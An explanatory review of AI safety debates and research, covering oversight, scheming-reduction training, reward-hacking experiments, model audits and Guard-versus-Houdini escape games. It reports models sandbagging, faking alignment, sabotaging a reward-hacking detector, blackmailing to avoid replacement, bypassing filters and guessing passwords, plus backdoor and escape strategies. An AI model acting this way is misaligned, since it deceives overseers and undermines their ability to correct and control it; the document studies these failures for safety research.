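Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, has worked out how AI could help with safety in more detail than the laboratories have. His *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems help to build more capable ones. In the other, people use AI systems that are still safe to get better at handling the next ones, which can then safely give them better help. He wants the safety loop either to move faster than the capability loop or to slow it down.

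An example with invented numbers shows why the speeds of the two loops matter, though nobody can measure either loop on a single scale. Suppose AI capability doubles every year. People can now safely handle 1.5 times the current capability, but this safe level doubles only every two years. Capability will pass the safe level after about 14 months. If AI labour makes the safe level double every year too, capability never catches up. If it doesn't, people can stop increasing capability for a while and keep working on safety. With these numbers, each month of pausing allows one more month of capability growth before capability passes the safe level.

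Carlsmith would use AI for more than safety research. It could also find and repair weaknesses in the world's software, watch for AI systems that have escaped, forecast risks, and help rival countries check that each is keeping an agreement. He thinks the best time for this work is a "sweet spot", when AI systems are good enough to make a radical difference to safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He proposes reaching that stage, staying there as long as possible, getting useful work out of the systems, and devoting much of it to safety.

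Every one of those steps could fail. People may not be able to tell good alignment research from research that merely looks good. An AI system might deliberately do worse work on safety than on other tasks. Any system capable enough to help might also be capable enough to escape. Even if there is a level of capability at which systems can help but can't escape, companies may not stay there for long or devote enough of their computing power to safety. Carlsmith acknowledges all of these problems, and he thinks people are right to distrust anyone who races toward dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last moment.

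MIRI's leaders want to stop much earlier because they expect AI labour to remain unsafe or unhelpful until people have made radical progress on alignment, which they think would take humans with enhanced abilities. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up such a powerful tool before seriously trying to use it. Still, he argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even automated researchers need time, and that people should at least build the means to slow down. A company six months ahead of its rivals could spend those months on safety, though that is not long and the rivals may be less careful. He would also make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that a system met clear safety standards. Bostrom would likewise save his pause for late in development, when there is a nearly finished system to work on.

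OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now accepts much of this. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he calls for AI-assisted alignment research and coordinated slowdowns, and concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He still sees people's need to defend against other AI as one strong reason to train smarter models quickly.

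Pachocki is also steering OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. He thinks a laboratory can't stay at the frontier any other way. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, and that the company admits it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. So the capability loop is already running, and Carlsmith's plan depends on competing companies putting enough of this AI labour into safety.

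### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep control of advanced AI without elaborate measures. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. People decide how much power to give a system, and in important settings they usually take their time. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Hospitals have already become somewhat more cautious about AI because a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

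On this view, a company will not put an AI system in charge of anything important until it has proved reliable in less important work, and a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail long before it was given such responsibility. Control comes from measures engineers already know: audits, monitoring, narrow permissions, automatic cut-offs and human approval for serious decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor would put much of the defence into things like email filters rather than rely on making the model safe, because a model can't determine from a request for a persuasive email whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords.

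Carlsmith agrees that such measures matter. He compares an AI system to an office worker who could embezzle money. The company relies on locks, auditors and courts as well as the worker's honesty. But Carlsmith worries that these protections would do less to deter a system far more capable than the people around it, because it would have many more ways to succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the gap in capability will grow so wide, because they think few real tasks leave much room to outperform people who have good tools. They also expect adoption to be slow, which fits hospitals better than software companies, where programmers took up AI agents within months. The OpenAI agents that got loose over the summer obtained access that nobody had decided to give them.

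Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has defended a similar view since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he described AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop step by step, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. In September 2026, he declined the blogger Scott Alexander's challenge to a debate and set out his arguments in an open letter instead. He objected to treating intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He wrote that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

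Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered in October that he needs no theory of intelligence to see that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects later models to be better still, and although progress must level off eventually, he thinks nobody has a good reason to believe it will do so just below human ability. He reminded Pinker of a 2022 debate about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do it easily. Alexander also cited studies of rats, primates and birds showing that animals that do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. He sees the same pattern in AI. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in each.

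Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He begins with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligence pretends to be aligned, cures most diseases and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three. In his subtitle, Pinker promises to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom", a distinction that lets him support safety engineering while rejecting the forecast of doom.

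Alexander has predicted more accurately whether models would improve, and his examples count against the idea that their abilities are a collection of unrelated tricks. But the examples don't show whether greater intelligence brings power. A model could know more chemistry than anyone alive and still need somebody to give it a laboratory. Companies buy these models to give them work, though, and under gradual deployment each task that goes well gives a company a reason to hand over a bigger one.

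## Whether alignment results from weaker systems hold for stronger ones

A company that gives an AI system a bigger job because the last one went well is assuming that the system will behave the same way when it has more power. In their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that the greatest difficulty in aligning a superintelligence is "navigating the gap between before and after". "After" begins when the AI becomes able to kill everyone and to stop its developers from changing its goals, and from then on it must never try to do either. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can test the company's assumption at that stage, where it matters most, and that all the experiments have to take place earlier, because a failed one afterwards would leave nobody to learn from it.

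A discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces a supplement to the book that uses an example to explain the gap between testing weaker systems and relying on stronger ones. Someone considering making a colleague, Bob, dictator of the country first makes him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses the position. But the townspeople are watching and can beat him up or refuse him the job, whereas a real dictator could send the army to intimidate parliament. Bob would therefore behave well in the town whether he was honest or just waiting for real power.

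Developers could stage a situation in which a system seems to have a real chance of taking over, or try to read its internal states and predict what it would do. According to the supplement, both methods depend on a theory of how the system's mind works, and nobody can check that theory in the real situation first. The theory would also have to predict how minds change as systems become more capable or build their own successors. Designers of space probes face a similar problem and sometimes succeed on the first try, but they can rely on well-tested physics.

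The argument that alignment results from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones applies even if AI improves gradually. Small improvements can add up to a level of capability at which methods that worked on weaker systems no longer work.

### The sharp left turn

Soares also makes a stronger prediction in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work really well in domains far beyond their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He predicts that their capabilities will carry over to these domains but their alignment won't.

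One reason to expect that alignment results from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones is that experience corrects false beliefs but not unwanted aims. If a system overestimates how much weight a bridge can carry, the bridge may fall, and the system can learn from the failure. But a system with aims its developers didn't intend can still design a sound bridge, so measuring the bridge won't reveal those aims.

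Other researchers claim the opposite, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. A model that has read widely can recognise that a plan would harm people long before it could carry the plan out, though it might not then avoid the plan. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will learn on their own and how much under supervision, and is mostly pessimistic. If people design the training for every new skill, they can add training in how to use it, but they can't do that for a system that spends a year teaching itself new fields.

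In a comment exchange on the review, one reader was fairly optimistic because capabilities seem to scale smoothly and developers can add whatever is missing with each new model. The reply, which its writer admitted was uncharitable, was that this amounts to expecting no sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet. The optimist made an exception for recursive self-improvement without people in the loop, which they wished governments would ban. That is a large exception now that OpenAI is steering its research towards recursive self-improvement. Smooth progress so far fits both views, since Soares expects the trouble to start only at the sharp left turn.

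### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human judgments, accepts much of the pessimists' case. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees that AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky often slides from this last point to a different claim, that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. He argues that researchers can build and study small examples of the failures they fear, such as a system that behaves well in order to deceive its overseers. Christiano concedes that researchers who fail to solve such deception may not notice other problems, but once they have solved it, they can study those too.

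He also doubts that alignment will ever have to carry over across a huge difference in intelligence, because developers keep training a system as it becomes more capable, and each round of training only has to keep it aligned until the next. He prefers animal breeding to natural selection as an analogy. He thinks people bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the whole current range of human behaviour, although the breeding might fail far beyond that range.

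Yudkowsky often imagines a system that conceals its abilities until it can strike. Christiano answers that training selects strongly for impressive work and against holding back, so people will see a system that does something slightly less impressive before they see one that can build molecular machines. This is a good argument against hidden abilities, but it is weaker against hidden aims, because a system could do its best work while waiting for an opportunity to act on those aims.

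Christiano worries that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He thinks having only one critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem only somewhat harder. He also expects little time between weak systems and very strong ones. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano’s disagreements with Yudkowsky* expects gradual improvement until systems can do research by themselves, then a jump to superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* gives Go as an example of a fast transition, saying that within a year AI went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. If AI research goes the same way, people will have only months to learn from the intermediate systems.

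### Whether failures would show up early

An alignment researcher in the discussion of the *non-review* extended the example of Bob, writing that there will be many generations of Bobs rather than just one. They will work first as interns, then as junior staff and managers, and perhaps one day as the mayor of a town. For the pessimists to be right, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still failing at plenty of other tasks. The researcher thought this highly unlikely and expected a series of increasingly large failures. If the outcome were still bad, people would have missed many chances to prevent it.

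Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of a misaligned model has a 20% chance of being detected. The chance that ten generations in a row go undetected is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the chance of detection is only 5% per generation, the chance that all ten go undetected rises to about 60%. This calculation treats the generations as independent, but they aren't, because developers train each model to avoid the bad behaviour they caught in earlier ones. That training may remove the aims behind the behaviour, or only the signs that revealed them.

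Other participants replied that people already see failures and patch each one without fixing the cause. One pointed out that even if monitoring improves after many failures, its first real test comes when a system is able to take over, and nobody can repeat that test. Another thought a capable system would see that misbehaving early was a stupid strategy. The OpenAI agents that got loose in the summer of 2026 confirm the researcher's forecast that some failures come early and in plain sight, but we can't infer from them whether a more capable system with lasting aims of its own would be as careless.

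When pressed on whether AI could ever take over, the researcher agreed that AI models could cause damage up to the level of extinction if they were deeply integrated into infrastructure and all turned malicious at once. But the researcher doubted that it made sense to think of them as a single entity. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough, also expects no single model to get far ahead. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes his reasons: new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far arrived very smoothly. Older models and rivals' models would then be strong enough to help monitor a new one.

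How much protection several monitors give depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, only one harmful action in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same actions, one in ten gets through, as with a single monitor. A reader of a post by Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, raised the problem of shared mistakes as an objection to handing alignment research over to AI. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and a field that relied on one model, or a few close relatives, would lose this protection.

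Anthropic's practice shows both the benefit and the difficulty of using AI models to help evaluate AI models. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* notes that Anthropic admitted using Claude Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the software that was being used to evaluate it. A misaligned model could have tampered with its own test. For a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had a different model, Claude Mythos 5, compare the draft alignment assessment with the company's internal records. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Mythos 5 found the draft honest but pointed out that it didn't cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, and that it understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later withdrew them. Anthropic revised the draft. The check was useful, though Anthropic had trained both models.

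### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. A rate just below it would still produce almost 3,000 failures a day in a system that handles ten million conversations a day. To bring the limit down to one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion trials without a failure.

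Independent trials are hard to get. If the 10,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios, each with 100 wordings, and the wording doesn't affect the model's behavior, the developer effectively has 100 trials and a limit of about 3%.

The limit also applies only to conditions that the model can't tell apart from real use. Suppose the model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 trials then provide information about real use, and the limit rises to 0.3%. If the model recognises every test, the clean results are compatible with any failure rate in real use.

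Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem even for people who don't expect AI to scheme. A model may have learned from its training data that contrived stories about secret memos are usually tests of good behaviour, and so behave well when it sees one, without any plan to deceive.

### Training a model not to scheme

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, published the best-known attempt to train scheming out of models. They focused on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. For example, a model might read in a company document that high chemistry scores would prevent its release, and then get some answers wrong on purpose.

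The researchers wrote a short set of principles requiring the model to take no covert actions and to report conflicts between its instructions instead of quietly resolving them. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about the principles before acting. They tested whether the training carried over to different tasks, using 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments in total. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had given it earlier, although further probing still brought out some misbehaviour.

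After the training, the models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when researchers edited the reasoning to remove these remarks, and rarer when they added them. So some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests, and the rate of covert actions may be higher than 0.4% in situations that don't look like tests.

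The experiment supports the laboratories' case, because a few general principles changed the models' behaviour in situations they had not been trained on. It also provides measured evidence of a problem the pessimists feared, since the safety method improved test results partly by making the model better at noticing tests. Neither model was capable of taking over, so the experiment does not show whether these results would hold for a model that was.

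### When cheating in training spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on reward hacking. They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit early with a result that counts as a pass. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because a model could cheat on them.

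The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also became more misaligned on every measure they used, though they had not trained it to behave in any of these ways. In one test, they asked it to work on code for a safety project to detect reward hacking, and it deliberately weakened the detector in 12% of attempts. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, listed such sabotage of alignment research among the year's warning signs.

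After ordinary safety training on human preferences in chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned when it worked on longer tasks with tools. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the misalignment. This is probably the pessimists' best small-scale example of alignment failing to carry over to new conditions.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies. The first two were preventing the model from cheating and making its safety training more varied. The third, more surprising remedy was inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers' explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions also learns to be the kind of character that breaks rules, whereas one that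 cheats with permission doesn't.

The researchers made the effect more likely by supplying the documents on cheating, so the 12% figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong. Still, they produced a dangerous kind of failure in a model too weak to do much harm, identified its cause and found an easy remedy, as Christiano had said people could.

### Are newer models better aligned?

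Developers now measure alignment mostly with automated audits. An AI auditor puts the model into hundreds of scenarios, such as running a shop on the dark web or facing shutdown unless it harms someone, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another model judges the transcripts. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and once co-led OpenAI's disbanded superalignment team, calls this method very imperfect but the best measure available.

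He was nervous in early 2025 because laboratories were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and the first models trained this way cheated on tests and lied a good deal. Most of them were also willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. By his account, things then improved quickly. On Anthropic's audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than the models of May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November) was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Anthropic added some training data to target blackmail and similar behaviour, and the rate in its tests fell to nearly zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

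Leike thinks evaluation awareness explains only a small part of this improvement. His best evidence is that Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and the resulting model was less aware of them and less misaligned. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common in this next model when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

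Anthropic's risk ratings have risen as its audit scores have improved. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* described the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. According to hugobowne's *Section 4a*, the company later called Claude Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model so far and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because risk depends on how much harm a misaligned action could do as well as how often one happens. If a new model misbehaves half as often but can do three times as much damage each time, the expected harm rises by half. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, the company rated the risk from Opus 5 as very low, but higher than for any model before Mythos Preview.

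Opus 5 did better on the audit than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and it helped with misuse less than any other model Anthropic tested. But it ignored explicit restrictions slightly more often than Mythos 5 did. It tried to get around a safety filter or network restriction, or to access a service without permission, in fewer than 0.01% of the internal uses Anthropic monitored. An early version accidentally logged out of a service tried common passwords to get back in. Anthropic judged that the model did these things to finish its users' tasks, not to pursue a goal of its own.

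The evidence on evaluation awareness is mixed. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test more often than earlier models. Opus 5 did so less often, and Anthropic doesn't know whether it suspected tests less or just mentioned its suspicions less. The model's internal activity showed that Opus 5 was sometimes aware of a grader without mentioning it, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still know it is in one. As a precaution, Anthropic also tested the model with real internal code and sessions that offered good opportunities to undermine the company's safety work. It thinks awareness is unlikely to have changed its overall conclusions.

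*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* argues that Anthropic sometimes offers more reassurance than its evidence supports, because it rests a favourable conclusion on a test that its own findings have put in doubt. The paper doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, adds that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence that the risk is low, since the risk can keep rising until a disaster happens. Some tests have also stopped being informative because models do too well on them. Anthropic used to cite its models' failures on a set of AI research tasks as evidence that they could not yet greatly speed up AI development. Opus 5 beats the highest human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, and the company no longer relies on them.

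The laboratories can fairly claim that newer models behave better in tests, and that fears that more reinforcement learning would inevitably make them worse have not come true so far. Most of the figures come from companies assessing their own products, but they include unflattering results, and a company trying only to look good would probably not have raised its own risk rating. The pessimists can fairly claim that the rating rose while the scores improved. Both sides expect good test scores from models that could not take over, so we can't tell from those scores whether the next few generations will be safe.

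### The problems that current models have not posed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks current models are "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) uses Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an unsolved question in computer science. Hubinger puts alignment at about the steam engine level if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, and he expects them to succeed in that case. But he thinks there is little evidence yet to rule out the Apollo level, because current models haven't posed the hard problems. People can still read what these models do and tell whether it is acceptable.

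At the start of 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance of catastrophe from three ways training might produce misaligned models. He revisited them in November 2025.

| How misalignment might arise | His estimate in early 2024 | His view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5%; increasingly unlikely |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Developers have met it, but only in a form that is easy to detect |
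| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world produces an agent with its own goals | 20–25% | Still the most worrying; developers have hardly met it |

The fall in the first estimate is good news, and Hubinger argued in 2023 that it was likely. Models trained only to predict text have remained predictors, even at a much larger scale.

He argues that today's evidence about misaligned characters may mislead. Pretraining teaches a model many characters, and reinforcement learning favours those that do well on its tasks. A weak model does badly when it tries to act as a real superintelligence would, so training favours simpler characters, including the melodramatic villains of science fiction. Those villains write down their plans and blackmail people, so developers catch them. A more capable model will be better at imagining how a real superintelligence would behave. Training could then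 favour that character, and a misaligned version of it would be much better at hiding.

Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks. Training a system to run a business for profit over several years, for example, rewards it for gaining money and influence and for staying in operation. He expects that enough training of this kind will produce an agent with lasting goals. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well in training so that developers don't change those goals, and training that scores only results could not correct them because the results would already look good. In 2025 he thought developers had done too little of this training to see the effect but were clearly moving towards doing more. Since then, laboratories have made long independent work one of their main selling points, so they are closer to the amount of training he described.

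Hubinger takes the one-try argument seriously in his proposals. He wants researchers to practise on "model organisms", models that they deliberately misalign and whose faults they therefore know, until they can design a training process that they trust without being able to check the result. He calls this "one-shotting alignment". He also hopes to examine models' internal activity, because a more capable model may be better at behaving well in a test but no better at keeping itself from thinking about the test. MIRI would reply that the step from model organisms to a real superintelligence still relies on an untested theory. Hubinger doesn't claim otherwise, but he thinks the practice would make the theory much better.

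Leike thinks people can avoid having to align a superintelligence themselves if they first build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. That model can then work on aligning its successors. People could check it because alignment research is their own field. Hubinger supports this plan, but warns that making the automated researcher trustworthy may require solving some of the hard problems first, and that a race could leave it too little time to solve the rest. Leike reports that his team spent much of 2025 on ways to supervise difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress.

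## Whether weaker supervisors can oversee stronger systems

Reinforcement learning can strengthen good attempts only if something distinguishes them from bad ones. Tests can do this for programs, and proof checkers can do it for formal proofs. But if a model writes a forty-page plan for making its successor safe, a person has to decide whether the plan is good, and someone who can't follow it will tend to prefer plans that sound convincing. Training then makes the model better at sounding convincing, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

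Scalable oversight means methods by which weaker supervisors, human or AI, judge the work of stronger systems. In 2022 researchers had no broadly superhuman system to test these methods on, so Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), chose tasks that specialists could do but that a language model and ordinary people each did badly alone. People who could chat with the unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they had done without it. This was encouraging, though *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in other studies the benefits of working with AI depended heavily on the task.

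### Debate, assistants and weak teachers

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which has argued better. Suppose the systems disagree about whether White can force a win within 40 turns from some chess position. With 30 legal moves at each turn, the game could go about 10⁵⁹ ways, far too many for anyone to examine. But if one system plays White, the other plays Black, and both play perfectly, the judge only needs to see the final position. *The Oversight Game* (2025) gives the general result that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

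Real debaters don't play perfectly, so researchers began testing debate with language models in 2023 and 2024. In one experiment, the judge could not read the article the debaters were arguing about, much as a person might be unable to follow a superintelligence's evidence. According to *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the 2024 studies found that a judge can become more accurate by interacting with a stronger system. *The Oversight Game* adds that oversight of strong models by weak ones worked in some conditions but failed when the capability gap was too large.

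Debates about large questions also run into the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater, Alice, can break her claim into a hundred difficult subclaims, one of which is false. Her opponent, Bob, may know that her conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false subclaim and show it to the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives Bob the easier job of assigning a probability to each subclaim. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and they debate it the same way. If Bob can't find the flaw, he can give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all hundred are true is only about 37%, so Alice has not made her case.

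An honest Bob can win this kind of debate against any incorrect argument. An honest Alice can win with a correct argument only if it is also stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Arguments that an AI system is safe may often be unstable because they combine many uncertain judgments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the separate concern that debaters could answer honestly and still reveal things in the transcript that people would not want disclosed.

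Another method, recursive reward modelling, uses models to help people supervise the training of other models. For example, people might first train a model to check whether a quotation appears in a source, a task they can judge without help. With that model's help, they judge whether summaries of single chapters are accurate, and use those judgments to train a second model. The second model helps them judge a summary of the whole book, and so on. Each model can make it possible to supervise a harder task, but its mistakes can also carry over to the next model.

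Weak-to-strong training relies on a model to outperform its supervisor, without making the supervisor any stronger. OpenAI researchers, including Jan Leike, introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small model, the teacher, stands in for people and labels examples, some of them incorrectly. A larger model, the student, learns from these labels, and the researchers compare it with a copy trained on correct ones. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the copy. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that students beat their teachers at classifying text, solving chess puzzles and predicting human preferences, but still fell short of models trained on correct labels. The method works because the larger model has already learned a good deal in pretraining, so the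 labels only have to show it which task to do. The danger is that a very capable student could learn to predict its teacher's judgments, including the mistakes, since that fits the labels even better.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels and his co-authors at MIT, who include Max Tegmark, wanted to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in capability grows. They treat it as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, usually the stronger player, which tries to get past it. They had language models play both roles against each other and converted the win rates into Elo scores, the kind of rating chess players have. If the Houdini's score is D points higher than the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability

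1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

When D is 0, this is 1/2. When D is 400, it is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%, and when D is 800, it is about 1%.

Each model also has a general Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. General ability improves results at a game only within a certain range. A toddler never wins at chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Engels and colleagues therefore assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general Elo, and levels off when further ability no longer helps. They found this pattern in a game where players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a count and the first to reach 21 wins. A model that always aims for 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't improve any further.

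They then used four games that resemble real oversight.

| Game | The Guard's task | Whose score rises faster with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the player who is secretly eliminating them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
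| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it passes its usual tests but gives a wrong answer for one chosen input. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but the Guards spotted the working ones just as easily as those of weaker Houdinis. In Wargames, the two players each submit five actions per simulated month to another model, the narrator, which decides what happens. After five months, the narrator rules on whether the AI has escaped.

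Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other results, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The other three are close to 1/11, the success rate the Elo formula gives if a 400-point gap in general ability produces an equal gap in the game. Much of the pessimism therefore comes from choosing such a large gap. The strongest and weakest models in the experiments were only 274 points apart, so the figures for a 400-point gap depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the data.

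The figures in the table already account for chains of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which people then trust to check the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In a game that favours neither side, overseeing a system 400 points stronger in one step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, so both succeed only 6% of the time. But if the Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time, and two steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. In some more favourable cases, a chain raises the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. If general ability helps both sides equally, a chain helps only when the supervisor would have the advantage against an equal. Developers who plan to have each model supervise the next should therefore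 look for checks that are much harder to cheat than to carry out.

### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues call the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control the Compton constant. The name refers to a story that physicist Arthur Compton approved the first nuclear test after calculating that it was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark wants companies building superintelligence to calculate this probability themselves. He puts it at 90%, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

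The paper he co-wrote contains no such estimate. It suggests estimating the constant by applying the same methods to more realistic settings, and notes that experts' guesses range from negligible to high enough to make losing control the default outcome. Three of the four games do have failure rates of roughly 90% at a 400-point gap, but turning that into a forecast requires assuming that a superintelligence would be about 400 points ahead of its best supervisor, that the fitted lines would continue that far, and that one defeat would mean permanent loss of control.

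The researchers also told the Houdinis to defeat their supervisors, so the failure rates apply only to an AI system that is trying to do that. If there were a 20% chance that a superintelligence would try, a 90% failure rate would mean an 18% chance of losing control. MIRI thinks nearly every superintelligence would try, which would put the chance near 90%.

The games may make oversight look harder than it is. Developers can examine a model's parameters, run it repeatedly, cut off its internet access and train monitors for the job, whereas these Guards were ordinary models with a prompt. But the games may also make oversight look too easy. Real attacks on software can be spread across many files, while these backdoors were often obvious to people. Strong debaters might work together to fool the judge. In Wargames, weak and strong models used much the same strategies, and a superintelligence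 could probably find better ones. The same scientist for the AI to manipulate, Dr Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot site, appeared in 12% of the transcripts. The experiments are useful for comparing methods of oversight, but they can't support a figure of 90%, or a reassuringly low one.

People may also have to pass such a test many times, and small risks add up. If each independent test carries a 1% risk of failure, the chance of passing them all falls to about half after 69 tests, or after seven if the risk is 10%. If each new flagship model counted as a test and four came out a year, a 1% risk would give people an even chance of keeping control for about 17 years. Releasing dangerous models less often would therefore help even if nobody found a better way to supervise them.

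### AI systems as alignment researchers

The laboratories hope AI will help find better methods of supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early attempt in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong training. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak teacher and a fully trained student. After five more days and about $18,000 of computing, the agents had recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that when one of the leading methods was tried on the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

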